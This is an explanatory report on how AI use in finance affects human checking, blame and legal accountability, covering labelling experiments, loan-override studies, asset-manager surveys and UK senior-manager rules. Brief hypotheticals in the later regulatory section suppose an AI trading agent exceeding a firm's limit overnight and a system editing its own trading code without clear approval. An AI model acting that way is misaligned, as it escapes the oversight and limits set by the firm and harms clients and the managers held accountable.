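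The experiment's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists error detection and requests for review among the main outcomes. It doesn't mention the split by organisation chart or the division of accountability, but the full analysis plan isn't public. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a blog post about a later version of the paper, Heil (2026) says that the researchers had not registered the split by organisation chart as their primary one.

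The researchers also could not randomly assign managers to firms, as they did with labels. Managers in firms with AI on the chart were more often middle managers (43% against 30%) and more often worked for organisations with over 10,000 people (31% against 17%). Wiles and colleagues checked whether daily AI use, working in the technology industry or firm size could explain the results, and none reproduced the whole pattern. They did not report the same check for seniority, which could matter because a middle manager may be readier than a finance director to ask for a second opinion, whether or not the firm has AI on its chart.

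The stories also differed in more than the label. In the "tool" story, managers had produced the drafts themselves with new software, while in the "AI employee" story they had received them from a subordinate who had been in the role for six months. Managers given the second story might check less because they hadn't written the drafts, or because six months without a reported problem had reassured them. The experiment can't separate these reasons from the effect of the word "employee".

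### What a request for another review means

Wiles told HCAMag that managers who asked for another review were "kicking it down the road". The paper's incentives suggest a kinder interpretation. When asking cost nothing, 98% of the tool group wanted another reviewer, so the researchers added stakes. Managers who asked gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. If q is a manager's estimate of the chance that she caught fewer than half, her expected gain from asking is:

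3q − 3(1 − q) = 6q − 3

A manager should ask whenever q is above 50%. In firms with AI on the organisation chart, managers caught only 37% of the errors on average even when they thought they were checking a tool's work, so asking was usually the right choice. Managers in these firms checked less well when the AI was labelled an "employee", but the label raised the share who made the right choice by about 17 percentage points.

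Whether the second review makes up for the weaker first one depends on the second reviewer. Suppose this person catches 37% of whatever errors remain. With the "tool" label, the first reviewer catches 37% and half the documents go on to a second, so together they catch:

0.37 + 0.63 × 0.50 × 0.37 = 49%

With the "AI employee" label, the first reviewer catches about 30% and passes on 72%:

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.72 × 0.37 = 49%

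The organisation finds the same share of errors but pays for more reviewing. If the label also makes the second reviewer less careful, so that he catches only 30% of the remaining errors, the total share found falls to 45%. These figures are illustrative, because the researchers did not follow the documents beyond the first reviewer. Heil quotes them as saying that a request for review also creates a record that the manager did not sign off alone. An investment committee that receives an AI-drafted business case with three names on it should therefore ask what each person checked.

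### The survey and the headlines

In the survey, 23% of managers had AI agents on a chart, and 31% said that their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate. These figures count managers, whom the researchers found through a network of paid experts, so they don't show how common either practice is across all companies. The language also varies within firms. Among managers with AI agents on a chart, 76% said that their organisation presents AI as a tool, and 51% said that it presents AI as a teammate.

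Employees may be less keen than their leaders on having AI employees. In firms without AI on the organisation chart, 58% of the managers who reviewed a tool's drafts said they would be comfortable managing an AI employee, but only 33% were comfortable with putting one on the chart.

Readers of the publicity could easily miss the lack of an overall effect. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which summarises a *Harvard Business Review* article by some of the researchers, says that managers identified 18% fewer errors when the researchers presented AI as an employee. It attributes this to a study of more than 1,200 managers but doesn't mention the subgroup or the null result. In *Fortune* (2026), Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, describes employees who felt able to shift accountability to the technology. However, Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* and HCAMag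 both explain that most managers' behaviour hardly changed.

The headline figure for the fall in accuracy has also changed slightly. It is 16% in the preliminary draft of March 2026 and in HCAMag's account of the July version, but 17% in Heil's account of the version he read in November. Heil's figures for review requests and accountability match those in the March draft. A change of one or two points is trivial compared with the uncertainty in a group of 60.

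### Sharing a mistake with an AI

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) predicted that people would hold a person more responsible for a team's error if the person had worked with an AI system rather than a human colleague. Earlier research suggested the opposite, since it had found that people distrust algorithms after an error and tend to excuse themselves when they can. In four studies, members of an online panel read about a two-member team that assessed bank loans. Some read that a person had worked with an AI system, and others that the person had worked with a human colleague. An internal investigation then found that the team had made a serious mistake (or, in one version, a minor one), but did not establish which member had caused it.

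Participants divided responsibility between the two members on a scale from 0 to 100. In some versions they imagined being the person in the story, and in others they judged a stranger.

| Study | People | Who judged | Mistake | Person's share with an AI | Person's share with a colleague | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | The person | Discriminatory lending | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 602 in both versions | An observer | Falsified client finances | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
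| 2 | | An observer | Wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 296 | The person | Loans that clients couldn't repay | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 601 in both versions | An observer | Discriminatory lending | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| 4 | | The person | Discriminatory lending | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

The person's share of responsibility was higher in every case when the teammate was an AI. (For the falsified accounts, the paper's overview gives a gap of 14.2 points, but 13.2 fits the averages and effect sizes in its detailed results.) The seriousness of the mistake made no significant difference to how participants assigned responsibility, even between a filing error and falsified accounts.

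The averages don't show how much observers disagreed. Answers about two humans clustered near an even split, since nothing in the story distinguished one colleague from the other. Answers about a person and an AI varied much more. If these answers followed a bell curve, about a quarter of the observers who read about the falsified finances would still have given the AI more than half of the responsibility.

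Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the studies, so readers can't check which analyses were planned. The first study alone would be weak evidence, because its difference only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.036). The later studies found the same result with much stronger statistics. However, all four used invented bank teams and asked people to imagine the consequences, so they can't show that the result holds for managers with jobs to lose.

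### Why people held the human responsible

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy, meaning how free someone seems to have been to choose what to do. People usually blame an employee less if she was following narrow orders. An AI system works within instructions and limits that others set, so participants may have seen its human teammate as the one who could question or overrule it.

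In the second study, participants also rated how autonomous the two team members were. They rated the person's autonomy about 17.6 points higher when the teammate was an AI. Each extra point of autonomy was associated with 0.30 more points of responsibility, so autonomy accounts for about 17.6 × 0.30 = 5.3 points of the average 12.2-point gap in responsibility, which is less than half.

The researchers tested two possible explanations. In the third study, working with an AI did not significantly increase the threat people felt to their self-worth, and those who did feel threatened accepted less responsibility, not more. The fourth study ruled out beliefs about whether an AI has a mind as an explanation.

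The evidence for autonomy also has a weakness, because participants rated autonomy after they assigned responsibility. To keep their answers consistent, those who had just held the loan officer responsible might have described him as free to choose. The researchers could test the autonomy explanation directly by telling some participants that the AI needed permission for every step and others that it acted alone. If the explanation is right, participants should assign the person a smaller share of responsibility when the AI is more independent. An analyst who used AI to summarise a loan contract would then be held more responsible for a mistake than a portfolio manager who only read the log of an AI's overnight trades.

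A less reassuring reading of these numbers is that a person who shares a mistake with an AI receives more responsibility than with a colleague, while people in total receive less. Two humans who share a mistake receive all 100 points between them, but the observers in the fourth study gave the human 64 points and the AI 36. This fits both the moral crumple zone and the responsibility gap.

The scale may exaggerate the second effect, because it did not include the bank's managers or the software supplier. A participant who wanted to hold the supplier responsible could only move the slider towards the AI. Managers in the organisation-chart experiment had more options and gave an AI tool only about 14 points, though they were judging a different kind of task.

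### Choosing an adviser who can take the blame

People who expect criticism may consider it when they choose an adviser. Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, in *Managerial advice-taking*, found that managers value being able to share responsibility with an adviser, even at the expense of accuracy. An invented example shows how this could work. A finance manager can consult a human adviser who is right 70% of the time or an AI that is right 80% of the time. An error would cost her £20,000 in lost pay and prospects if she took all the blame. If the human adviser would take half of it, her expected cost is:

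0.30 × 0.50 × £20,000 = £3,000

If the AI would take 19% of the blame, her expected cost is:

0.20 × 0.81 × £20,000 = £3,240

The finance manager chooses the human, although the AI would make a third fewer errors. If the AI could take 27% of the blame, her cost would fall to £2,920 and she would switch. Managers in firms with AI on the organisation chart gave that share to the AI employee, and a smaller share to the AI tool. Calling an AI an employee could therefore encourage people to use it, even if it were no better. The calculation holds only if her superiors would divide the blame as she does, and neither research team asked superiors.

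Clients can have the same motive. *Delegation Decisions in Finance* (Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues, 2023) found that clients with a stronger tendency to shift blame were more likely to delegate their investment decisions. Part of what such clients want from an asset manager is someone else to hold responsible for losses. If the manager then blames an AI, the client may feel cheated, regardless of who is liable under the contract.

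### Why the two results differ

The results contradict each other less than they first appear, because the researchers made different comparisons. Wiles and colleagues mainly compared an AI employee with an AI tool, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a human. The "human employee" column in the first table allows a rough version of the second comparison. In firms without AI on the chart, managers kept 62 points when ALEX-3 had drafted the documents and 56 when Alex had, a difference in the same direction as Nyilasy and colleagues found. In firms with AI on the chart, the difference was reversed, with managers keeping 42 points for ALEX-3 and 57 for Alex. Averaged over all firms, the gap is about 2 points, which is well within the range of chance.

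The label alone can't explain why managers in firms with AI on the organisation chart behaved differently, if they did. Nyilasy and colleagues also described the AI as a member of a team, and their participants still assigned more responsibility to the human. Experience at work is a more likely explanation. Krass reports that one manager's firm has an AI agent named Kevin, and that people there respond to errors by asking why Kevin made a mistake. Managers who regularly hear an AI blamed for errors may also blame it in an experiment, while other managers know "AI employee" only as a phrase in the scenario. Running the bank scenarios with managers from both kinds of firm would test this.

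The difference between the tasks explains less. A manager who reviews a draft has a specific duty to catch errors, whereas the two members of the loan team shared the whole job, and that could change how much responsibility people accept in general. But managers in both kinds of firm reviewed the same documents under the same labels, so the task can't explain why the two groups of managers differed.

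Working with an AI instead of a colleague also seems to add about as much responsibility when people judge themselves as when they judge someone else. In the fourth bank study, people who imagined being the loan officer gave themselves 8.5 points less responsibility than observers gave him when his teammate was an AI, and 9.8 points less when it was a colleague. Nobody has yet tested people with a stake in the answer, such as trustees who have lost money or an executive who bought the software.

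Another possibility is that people rely on assumptions about AI mainly when they don't know what caused the error. The bank stories didn't give the cause, whereas managers in the document experiment knew that the drafter had made the errors and that they had missed them. Neither team tested this explanation by varying how much people knew. It matters for investment because a firm can often establish the cause afterwards. If a shipping company's debts went into a forecast in the wrong currency, the files may show whether the AI misread them or the analyst overwrote the right figure. The firm would then have less reason to consider which of the two seemed more autonomous.

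The timing of the question may matter most. Wiles and colleagues asked managers about accountability when nothing had gone wrong, while Nyilasy and colleagues asked after telling people that clients had suffered discrimination or that the team had broken rules. The same person could give both answers. An analyst may check an AI's memo lightly because it feels like someone else's work. After a loss, she may find that her colleagues hold her more responsible than if a junior had written the memo, which would make her a moral crumple zone partly through her own inattention.

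That sequence assumes that people check less because they feel less responsible, but there is little evidence for this. Managers divided accountability after finishing their reviews, so those who knew they had done a poor job may have shifted responsibility to the AI to excuse themselves. In firms with fewer than 1,000 employees, the "AI employee" label moved about 5.5 points of accountability to the AI, a more precise estimate than the one for firms with AI on the chart. Yet the label had almost no effect on these managers' accuracy or their requests for another review, so they apparently checked just as well despite feeling less responsible.

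A portfolio manager may sincerely accept full responsibility for a trade yet not open the files behind it. Researchers would learn more by studying both checking and acceptance of responsibility in the same people. They could give finance managers a business case with a planted error in its sales forecast, record whether each manager found it, and then announce that the project had lost money. Managers, their superiors and the company's shareholders could then each divide the responsibility, first without knowing where the error came from and again after seeing the record.

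## What studies and surveys of working organisations show

A few researchers have studied what people do in real jobs with real customers at banks and lending companies, a question that experiments with invented budgets and bank teams don't settle. Most of their evidence concerns loans, which suit this research because borrowers either repay or default, usually within a few years.

### Advice from a banker and an AI

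In 2021, Yang and colleagues worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering a product that would let customers invest in personal loans to strangers. The researchers wanted to know whether customers would treat an AI's advice differently if a banker had helped produce it.

To produce the AI's advice, the researchers first trained a neural network on about 1.06 million past loans from a lending platform. The network estimated the chance of default from seven facts, such as the interest rate and the borrower's income and occupation. Its predictions were correct for 73% of the loans the researchers had held back for testing. The AI recommended a loan if the expected payoff was higher than from not investing, and rated the loan's risk on a seven-step scale.

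To make the joint advice, 27 experienced bankers each assessed ten loans, saw the AI's risk ratings, and assessed the loans again. The researchers hid whether the AI would invest so that the bankers would think about its ratings instead of copying its answer. Each banker earned €10 for each correct recommendation in two randomly chosen decisions.

The bankers moved towards the AI's view but did not fully adopt it. Their final recommendations matched the AI's in 70% of cases and were about 3 percentage points less accurate, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yang and colleagues conclude that giving a banker the final say did not reduce the quality of the advice. With only 27 bankers, though, the result is compatible with their accuracy being anywhere from about 8 points worse than the AI's to 2 points better.

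The figures also show how good the bankers' disagreements were. A recommendation to invest or not is either right or wrong, so whenever a banker and the AI disagreed, exactly one of them was right. If x is the share of disagreements in which the banker was right:

0.30 × [x − (1 − x)] = −0.03, so x = 0.45

The bankers did slightly worse than chance when they departed from the AI, and they had no information about the borrowers that the AI lacked.

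### Why customers preferred the joint advice

Research assistants then recruited customers in two branches, and the analysis included 130 of them. Each customer had €100 to invest in each of ten loans, and decided once before and once after receiving advice. At least one in ten customers would receive the actual result of one of their decisions. One group was told that the advice came from an AI, and another that it came from a banker working with an AI. A third group received the same joint advice but was told only about the banker.

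Customers' final decisions matched the joint advice about 15 percentage points more often than they matched the AI's advice, after adjusting for other differences. The two kinds of advice differed on six of the ten loans. On the other four, only the description of the adviser changed, yet customers followed the joint advice 79% of the time and the AI's 68% of the time.

The banker's involvement raised agreement by 21 points for the riskier loans and by 9 points for the others. The 9-point increase was not statistically significant, and the difference between the two increases could be due to chance. However, an online experiment with 87 people found a similar pattern.

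Customers seem to have followed the joint advice for some reason other than thinking it was better. The group that heard only about a banker followed the advice about as closely, so the combination of banker and AI was not what attracted them. In the online experiment, Yang and colleagues stated an accuracy of 70% for both kinds of adviser, but people expected bankers to be right less often than that. A banker's involvement increased emotional trust among people who were unsure of their own decisions, and people with more of this trust followed the advice more often.

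Customers might also like having someone to share the blame. The online experiment tested this by asking participants who was responsible for the investment decision. Those whose adviser was a banker working with an AI were about 14 percentage points more likely to give the adviser some responsibility, but the sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment neither supports this explanation nor rules it out.

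Yang and colleagues estimate that the joint advice raised customers' final payoffs by 45%, although it was right about seven loans out of ten, exactly as often as the AI's advice. The estimate is so large because it comes from a logarithmic scale, which gives near-total losses a lot of weight. If customers lost the whole €100 in a default, avoiding that loss in 8 more cases out of 100 would be enough to produce the estimate, but would raise the average payoff by only €8.

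Unlike these customers, an investment committee has to justify its decisions to others and can question whoever brings the advice. It also receives a memo with arguments, whereas the bank's customers saw a recommendation and a risk rating. But a committee may find an AI's proposal more convincing when an analyst its members know presents it, especially if the investment is risky. Her name on the memo would then make approval more likely even if she had not made the proposal more accurate. The committee could check whether she had by asking what she changed and how her earlier changes turned out. Researchers could answer the first question in the savings bank study because the bankers recorded their views before and after seeing the AI's ratings.

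### Bankers who trust tools they don't understand

People can also check an analysis without understanding how their software produced it. *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide* (Anthony, 2021) reports a two-year ethnography, based on observing four groups at work in an investment bank. Anthony looked at how these groups convinced themselves that a financial analysis was trustworthy. This is hard to establish for a company's valuation because nobody can test it the way an engineer tests a beam.

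In some groups, junior bankers assembled the data and ran the tools, and only senior bankers interpreted the results. Anthony calls this partitioning. Juniors and seniors in these groups routinely took the algorithms for granted without understanding them. In the other groups, juniors interpreted the results too, and seniors gave them feedback on their reasoning and choices. She calls this co-construction. These bankers knew about the algorithms in their tools and understood how these could affect an analysis.

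Suppose a tool fills gaps in a shipping company's debt data with the industry average. In a partitioned group, the junior banker checks that she has entered the data correctly, and the senior banker checks that the valuation looks sensible compared with those of similar companies, but neither knows that the tool used averages. In a co-construction group, the senior banker asks the junior why the debts are so low, and she has to find out.

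If the valuation is wrong, two people in the partitioned group can describe what they did, but nobody can explain the number. A second signature wouldn't help much, because neither person's job covers the whole valuation. Anthony also found that partitioning limited what juniors learned and affected their careers, which should worry a firm that expects today's juniors to supervise its AI systems in ten years.

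The study covers one bank, and the groups chose their own ways of working, so other differences between them may have contributed. It also predates ChatGPT. *Three Essays on the Relationship Between Technological Tools and Knowledge Work* (Anthony, 2018) already drew on two years of fieldwork in an investment bank. An AI that assembles the data and drafts the interpretation could leave a junior with neither task. But a firm could use the time saved to have the junior defend the draft to a senior colleague, which is much closer to co-construction.

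### When loan officers overrule a model

The most detailed evidence on overrides comes from a company in China's Zhejiang province that lends to small businesses. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* how the company relied on human experts until 2020 and then let an AI model decide every application. When regulators capped interest rates, the company could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover likely losses, and the model rejected so many applications that the company struggled to grow. In mid-2023, the company gave newly hired loan officers the final say.

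The model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend approval or rejection, an amount, an interest rate and a term. A loan officer then meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who handled the application, and makes the decision.

For loans that officers approved in 2024, Chen and colleagues compared the profit on the officer's terms with an estimate of the profit on the AI's terms. The officers did better in 52% of cases, but on average they earned less, by about 0.5% of the amount lent, because their bad decisions cost more than their good ones gained. A company would therefore rate its officers more favourably if it counted how often they beat the AI than if it measured total profit.

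The AI had recommended rejecting 61% of these loans. The company had brought in officers because the model rejected too many people, so this override rate is less alarming than it would be at most firms. That history also makes the profit comparison harder to interpret. According to later slides for the study, *The value of Man in AI and Man*, the researchers assume that money from a rejected loan would have gone to other borrowers at the previous month's average interest rate. But the company had trouble finding enough borrowers whom the model would accept. If the money would have sat idle, the estimate understates the officers' value.

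The researchers also assume that borrowers would have been about as likely to default on the AI's terms as on the officer's. Because they studied only approved loans, they can't show how often officers rejected good borrowers whom the AI would have accepted.

The officers' results varied widely, and Chen and colleagues looked for circumstances associated with better or worse decisions. The table shows the size of each association as a share of the standard deviation in the profit difference.

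| Circumstance | Examples | Officer's contribution to profit | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer used information that is hard to put into a model | Notes on suppliers, family support or the reasons for a lawsuit | Higher | 3–13% |
| The officer had a personal connection or a target to meet | Knowing the borrower, or having approved fewer loans than colleagues | Lower | 9–16% |
| The case was complicated | A borrower with other loans, or in an industry new to the officer | Lower | 10–21% |
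| The officer was probably tired | The busiest hours, or the half hour before dinner | Lower | 4–6% |

These are correlations, and officers may, for instance, write longer notes about borrowers who were already promising. The table is still a reason to be careful with override rates, because they count both an officer who approves a friend's loan and one who has learned why a lawsuit is harmless as exercising judgement.

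From July 2024, the company also explicitly judged its officers on the default rate of their loans over the previous 12 months. After that, hard-to-model information added more to profits, and personal connections did less damage. Complicated cases and tiredness did more damage, perhaps because the new policy demanded more careful thought. There was no comparison group, so another change at the company that summer could explain these differences. The result is still plausible, because making officers answer for defaults could discourage favours to friends but couldn't reduce tiredness.

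### Whether the person knows something the model doesn't

Randomised evidence suggests that discretion can help. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a company that supplies credit scores to businesses deciding how much credit to give their customers. They gave half of these lenders a slider for adjusting the machine's score. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, lenders with more discretion reduced their credit risk further, especially for private companies without social media accounts. The machine presumably has the least information about these customers.

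The savings bankers may have added so little because they and the AI saw the same seven facts about each borrower, whereas the Chinese loan officers could ask applicants questions.

*Second Opinions* is a study of the American lending platform LendingClub, which randomly selected some borrowers for human checks after an algorithm had priced their loans. Reviewers raised these borrowers' interest rates above those of others whose credit profiles looked identical. The increases predicted defaults that the AI had missed, even though the researchers think the reviewers had the same information and interpreted it differently. Reviewers may also have raised rates to protect themselves, since a borrower who defaults causes a reviewer more trouble than one who repays at too high a rate.

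In another lending experiment, evaluators saw the main factors behind an algorithm's decisions. A researcher told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that this hardly changed how often they disagreed with the algorithm, but made them better at choosing when to disagree. The evaluators and algorithm together did better than either did alone. In the MIT Solve experiment, by contrast, written reasons made people more compliant without improving their choices. One likely reason for the different results is that noticing when two of a lending algorithm's factors contradict each other is easier than checking a paragraph of opinion about a health project.

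The evidence on professional investors is less direct. In a study led by a Harvard Business School professor, a neural network trained on fund data from 1990 to 2023 predicted about 71% of fund managers' decisions to buy, sell or hold a share, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). The trades it failed to predict were more closely associated with beating the market, according to investingLive's summary of a Bloomberg report (2026).

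This could mean that managers add value when they depart from routine, or that better managers make more unusual trades. The managers weren't responding to the model's predictions, so the study can't show what would happen if they could overrule an AI. To test its overrides, a fund would need to save each recommendation before the portfolio manager acted, then track the investments she rejected as well as those she made.

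### What asset managers say about their use of AI

Surveys cover many more firms, but in much less detail. The investment consultancy Mercer surveyed 131 asset managers worldwide in February 2026 and reported the results in *AI is boosting asset managers’ investment operations* (2026). It found that 55% had integrated AI into at least one investment process, 27% were running pilots or similar trials, and 18% had not integrated it.

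| What the firms reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Greater operational efficiency | 69% |
| Faster or better insights | 55% |
| Measurably better investment returns | 8% |
| Lower portfolio volatility | 8% |
| AI with some autonomy to make investment recommendations or trades | 5% |

The last figure represents six or seven firms. Mercer's *Moving Beyond the AI Pitch* puts the share using AI for decision-making at 6%, which differs from that figure by about one firm. Managers most often use AI for research, processing outside data and spotting market trends, and much less often for building portfolios or carrying out trades.

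The typical firm in the survey keeps people in charge of the decision and uses AI in the work that leads up to it. Formal authority is unchanged, but we can infer little from this about who has real authority. If an AI system selects which 30 of 3,000 companies an analyst reads about, it has influenced the portfolio before anyone makes a recommendation, yet a firm could truthfully put that system in the "research" category.

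In the same survey, 63% of firms used suppliers' standard AI products, and 57% had between one and five full-time employees dedicated to AI in the investment team. Those employees may be the only people at the firm who can explain how the system works, and at some firms even they would have to ask the supplier.

### Why the official count is so much lower

ESMA's *Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025) found far less use of AI. ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, searched 825,000 documents from 44,000 funds for mentions of artificial intelligence or machine learning. Its staff then read the matches to separate funds that used AI to invest from those that only invested in AI companies. They found 145 funds (about 0.3%) that used AI to invest.

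The number of funds on the market that declared using AI rose from 57 in early 2020 to 115 in mid-2023, then fell to 106 in early 2024. Those 106 funds managed just over €13 billion, about 0.1% of the money in the EU's main type of retail fund. AI appeared to be the main driver of decisions in only about 30% of the funds that declared it, and these were mostly small.

Some of the gap between 55% and 0.3% reflects timing, since Mercer's survey came two years after ESMA's count ended. The measures also differ, because Mercer counted firms that used AI anywhere in an investment process, while ESMA counted funds whose documents mentioned it. Suppose 100 firms run 80 funds each, and 55 of the firms each use AI in just one fund. Mercer's method gives 55%. Only 55 of the 8,000 funds use AI, which is 0.7%, and if half of those funds mention it in their documents, ESMA's method gives about 0.3%.

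Many firms probably use AI across several funds without mentioning it. Fund documents usually describe the investment strategy, which doesn't change when an analyst uses AI to summarise company reports. ESMA says its figures probably miss this kind of use. Only one fund mentioned generative AI, in a marketing document, although large asset managers were already testing it.

Incentives may widen the gap further. A manager answering a consultant's survey has some reason to appear modern, particularly if the consultant advises clients on which managers to hire. The same manager has reason to be careful in a prospectus, because exaggerating the use of AI can bring trouble with regulators. Neither the survey figure nor the prospectus figure is a good estimate of how many investment decisions AI influences. If a fund's documents don't mention AI, its managers may still have used it.

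The surveys can't show how fast this is changing either. ESMA cites earlier survey evidence that 54% of managers used AI in their strategies or research, almost the same as Mercer's 55% in 2026. InvestorDaily reports that 90% of the 150 managers in Mercer's 2024 survey were using AI or planned to. But "using" AI may mean only that some analysts have a chatbot, whereas "integrating" it suggests that AI is a settled part of the process, so the share could stay the same while actual use grew a lot.

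### Whether AI has improved returns

Few firms in Mercer's survey reported better returns, but this may be as much because improvements are hard to detect as because AI has little effect. A manager can see within weeks that analysts finish their memos sooner. It could take decades to establish that a portfolio manager's returns have improved by 2 points a year, as the earlier example of skill and luck showed. Some of the ten or so firms that reported an improvement may have had a lucky year, and some of the others may have benefited without being able to tell.

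ESMA compared the returns of funds that declared using AI with those of other funds and found no significant difference. For shares, the sample included only 35 AI funds with enough data. After adjusting for risk, the uncertainty range for their returns was roughly 0.9 percentage points a year worse to 0.8 points better than other funds. Funds that used AI without declaring it would have been counted in the comparison group, which would tend to hide any effect.

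*Generative AI and Asset Management* estimated hedge funds' reliance on AI by measuring how strongly their portfolio decisions responded to AI-produced information, rather than relying on what managers said. Funds that relied on it more earned returns 1.8 to 3.5 percentage points a year higher. The comparison took account of how returns changed over time, which is better than just comparing good funds with bad ones. However, the benefit was associated with having AI specialists on staff, so a firm that only bought the software might not see the same gain.

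Even a well-established gain from AI decision support wouldn't show who made the decisions. A hedge fund's trades can follow an AI's analysis because portfolio managers studied it and agreed, or because they stopped looking for other evidence.

### Firms' own accounts of who decides

Fund documents are among the few accounts of AI use that firms write knowing a regulator may read them. ESMA quotes one fund's promise of growth "primarily through" a model that scores shares with the help of AI. Another fund's manager uses machine learning "to help identify" shares likely to beat the market. ESMA counted AI as the main decision-maker in the first fund but not in the second, and admits that such judgements are partly subjective because the documents don't always make the human role clear. A client can't tell from either phrase who can reject the model's choice or who has to explain a bad one.

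Public descriptions of other systems leave similar gaps. A client of Man Group would want to know who approves AlphaGPT's trading ideas for use with real money, and whether that person sees the ideas that failed the tests. Robeco at least says that a person makes the portfolio decision. Smart Wealth's system reportedly decides alone, so a client would have to question whoever set its limits.

These descriptions may all be accurate, but they describe how the work is supposed to happen. Suppose two firms both say that a portfolio manager approves every trade. One manager rejects 200 of the AI's 2,000 proposals in a year, and the other rejects none, either because the AI is excellent or because she approves whatever appears on the screen. Both firms would give the same answer in a survey, and the second manager may sincerely believe she is exercising judgement.

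The number of AI recommendations that staff reject wouldn't show whether their overrides help either, as the study of Chinese loan officers showed. Chen and colleagues could evaluate those officers because the company kept the AI's recommendation, the officer's decision and comments, and the borrower's repayments. An asset manager could keep similar records, including what happened to the investments it rejected. A fund with thousands of trades could eventually use them to tell whether overrides improve its results. A company that approves four plants a decade would never have enough cases to do this, but it could still find out who had disagreed with the AI and why.

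## What law and regulators require of the people in charge

Nobody can fine, ban or sue an AI system, so legal responsibility falls on the firm or person behind it, usually the firm first. An asset manager that breaks a rule or its contract with a pension scheme can be liable whether an analyst or an AI made the mistake. Individuals are liable only under narrower conditions, which differ between countries. A manufacturer doesn't need a financial regulator's permission to build a factory, so its directors are accountable mainly under company law.

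### Reasonable steps in the UK

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) approves the senior managers of UK financial firms, including asset managers. Each has a Statement of Responsibilities that lists the areas they run. Under section 66A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the FCA can act against a senior manager over a firm's breach if it shows that:

1. the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
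2. the person was a senior manager at the time;
3. they were responsible for managing the activity in which the breach happened; and
4. they did not take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it.

Parliament planned to make bank managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped this requirement in 2016. The regulator must now prove that they did not. Losing money isn't a breach in itself, so a senior manager whose fund lost money on a shipping company is not liable under this test if the firm followed the rules.

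Suppose instead that an AI agent rebalances the fund overnight and exceeds a limit the firm had to observe. Under its guidance, the FCA would compare the senior manager's conduct with that of a competent manager in the same role at the time, without hindsight. It would want to know who tested the agent before it went live, who received the alerts, and what the senior manager did after the first warning. A separate conduct rule requires senior managers to delegate only to an "appropriate person" and to oversee the work. Since software isn't a person, the natural reading is that the senior manager has delegated to the head of the team that runs the agent, and has to supervise him.

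It isn't always obvious which senior manager is responsible for an AI tool. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that regulators see no need for a dedicated AI role and expects attention to fall on the chief operations function, which normally covers technology. Only banks, insurers and the largest other firms have that function, so many asset managers must find someone else. Whoever runs the investment team is also partly responsible for an AI that writes investment memos. If each executive assumes the other is responsible, the firm has a problem even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

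The rules also apply to some staff below senior managers. Firms must certify each year that staff in certain roles are fit to perform them. Where a firm's trading counts as algorithmic, these roles include approving a trading algorithm or a change to one. This is awkward to apply to a system that edits its own code over a weekend, because the firm needs to be able to say who approved any edit that changes how the system trades.

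The Pensions Act 1995 protects a pension scheme's trustees from responsibility for a fund manager's mistakes if they took reasonable steps to satisfy themselves that the manager had suitable knowledge and experience and was working competently. Trustees who hire a firm that runs its portfolios with AI should therefore ask about the people who supervise the AI. The Act also requires trustees to take "proper advice" before they invest, which it defines as advice from a suitably authorised or qualified person, so a chatbot's answer wouldn't count.

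### Where the Mills Review sees strain

The Mills Review examines how well the Senior Managers Regime would work for each of the five roles a person can have when working with AI. It finds that the regime works well for operators, collaborators and consultants, although consultants may need to challenge the AI's output effectively. For approvers, accountability remains clear but oversight becomes harder. Where people are observers, the Review expects firms to struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control.

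The Review isn't entirely consistent about how serious this is. It says in a chart that accountability "remains clear" even for observers, but warns in the text that the regulator might be unable to identify a "de facto responsible party". Both can be true, because the Statement of Responsibilities will always name somebody but can't show that the named person was in control.

The experiments suggest that the trouble may start earlier than the Review indicates. The MIT Solve screeners, roughly in the consultant role, made every decision themselves, yet they overrode the AI's wrongful rejections much less often when those rejections came with reasons. A firm could easily document that these people made the decisions, and the regime would appear to be working even though many of them had exercised little judgement of their own.

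Firms that responded to the Review wanted to know which steps count as reasonable, and none wanted to change the accountability model. The Review also argues for personal accountability because a firm racing to adopt AI might treat fines as a cost of doing business, while a manager can't treat damage to her own career that way. It adds that more transparent models and better testing tools could make reasonable steps easier to take. It recommends that the FCA keep clarifying how the rules apply and says that some frameworks will need to adapt if firms move beyond the approver role.

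The Review doesn't settle what those steps are, and the law firm CMS doesn't expect the coming reforms of the regime to do so either. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) lists other changes to the regime that took effect in April and July 2026.

The Review covers retail finance, so it doesn't deal with an asset manager investing for a pension scheme. Its analysis of senior managers carries over fairly well, because the same statutory test applies to them at both kinds of firm, but its analysis of the Consumer Duty mostly doesn't, because that duty protects retail customers. For asset managers, Buzzacott's *AI in asset management* cites a March 2026 FCA report on regulatory priorities. The FCA expects firms that use AI to have clear governance, oversight and risk management, and sees their reliance on outside suppliers as a source of concentration risk.

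### The FCA's guide

The FCA published its promised guide to good and poor practice, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October 2026. The House of Commons Treasury Committee had asked for practical guidance by the end of the year. The guide draws its examples from supervision, discussions with industry and the FCA's own testing programmes. An article by the law firm Latham & Watkins, republished in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), says that the guide concentrates on the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience.

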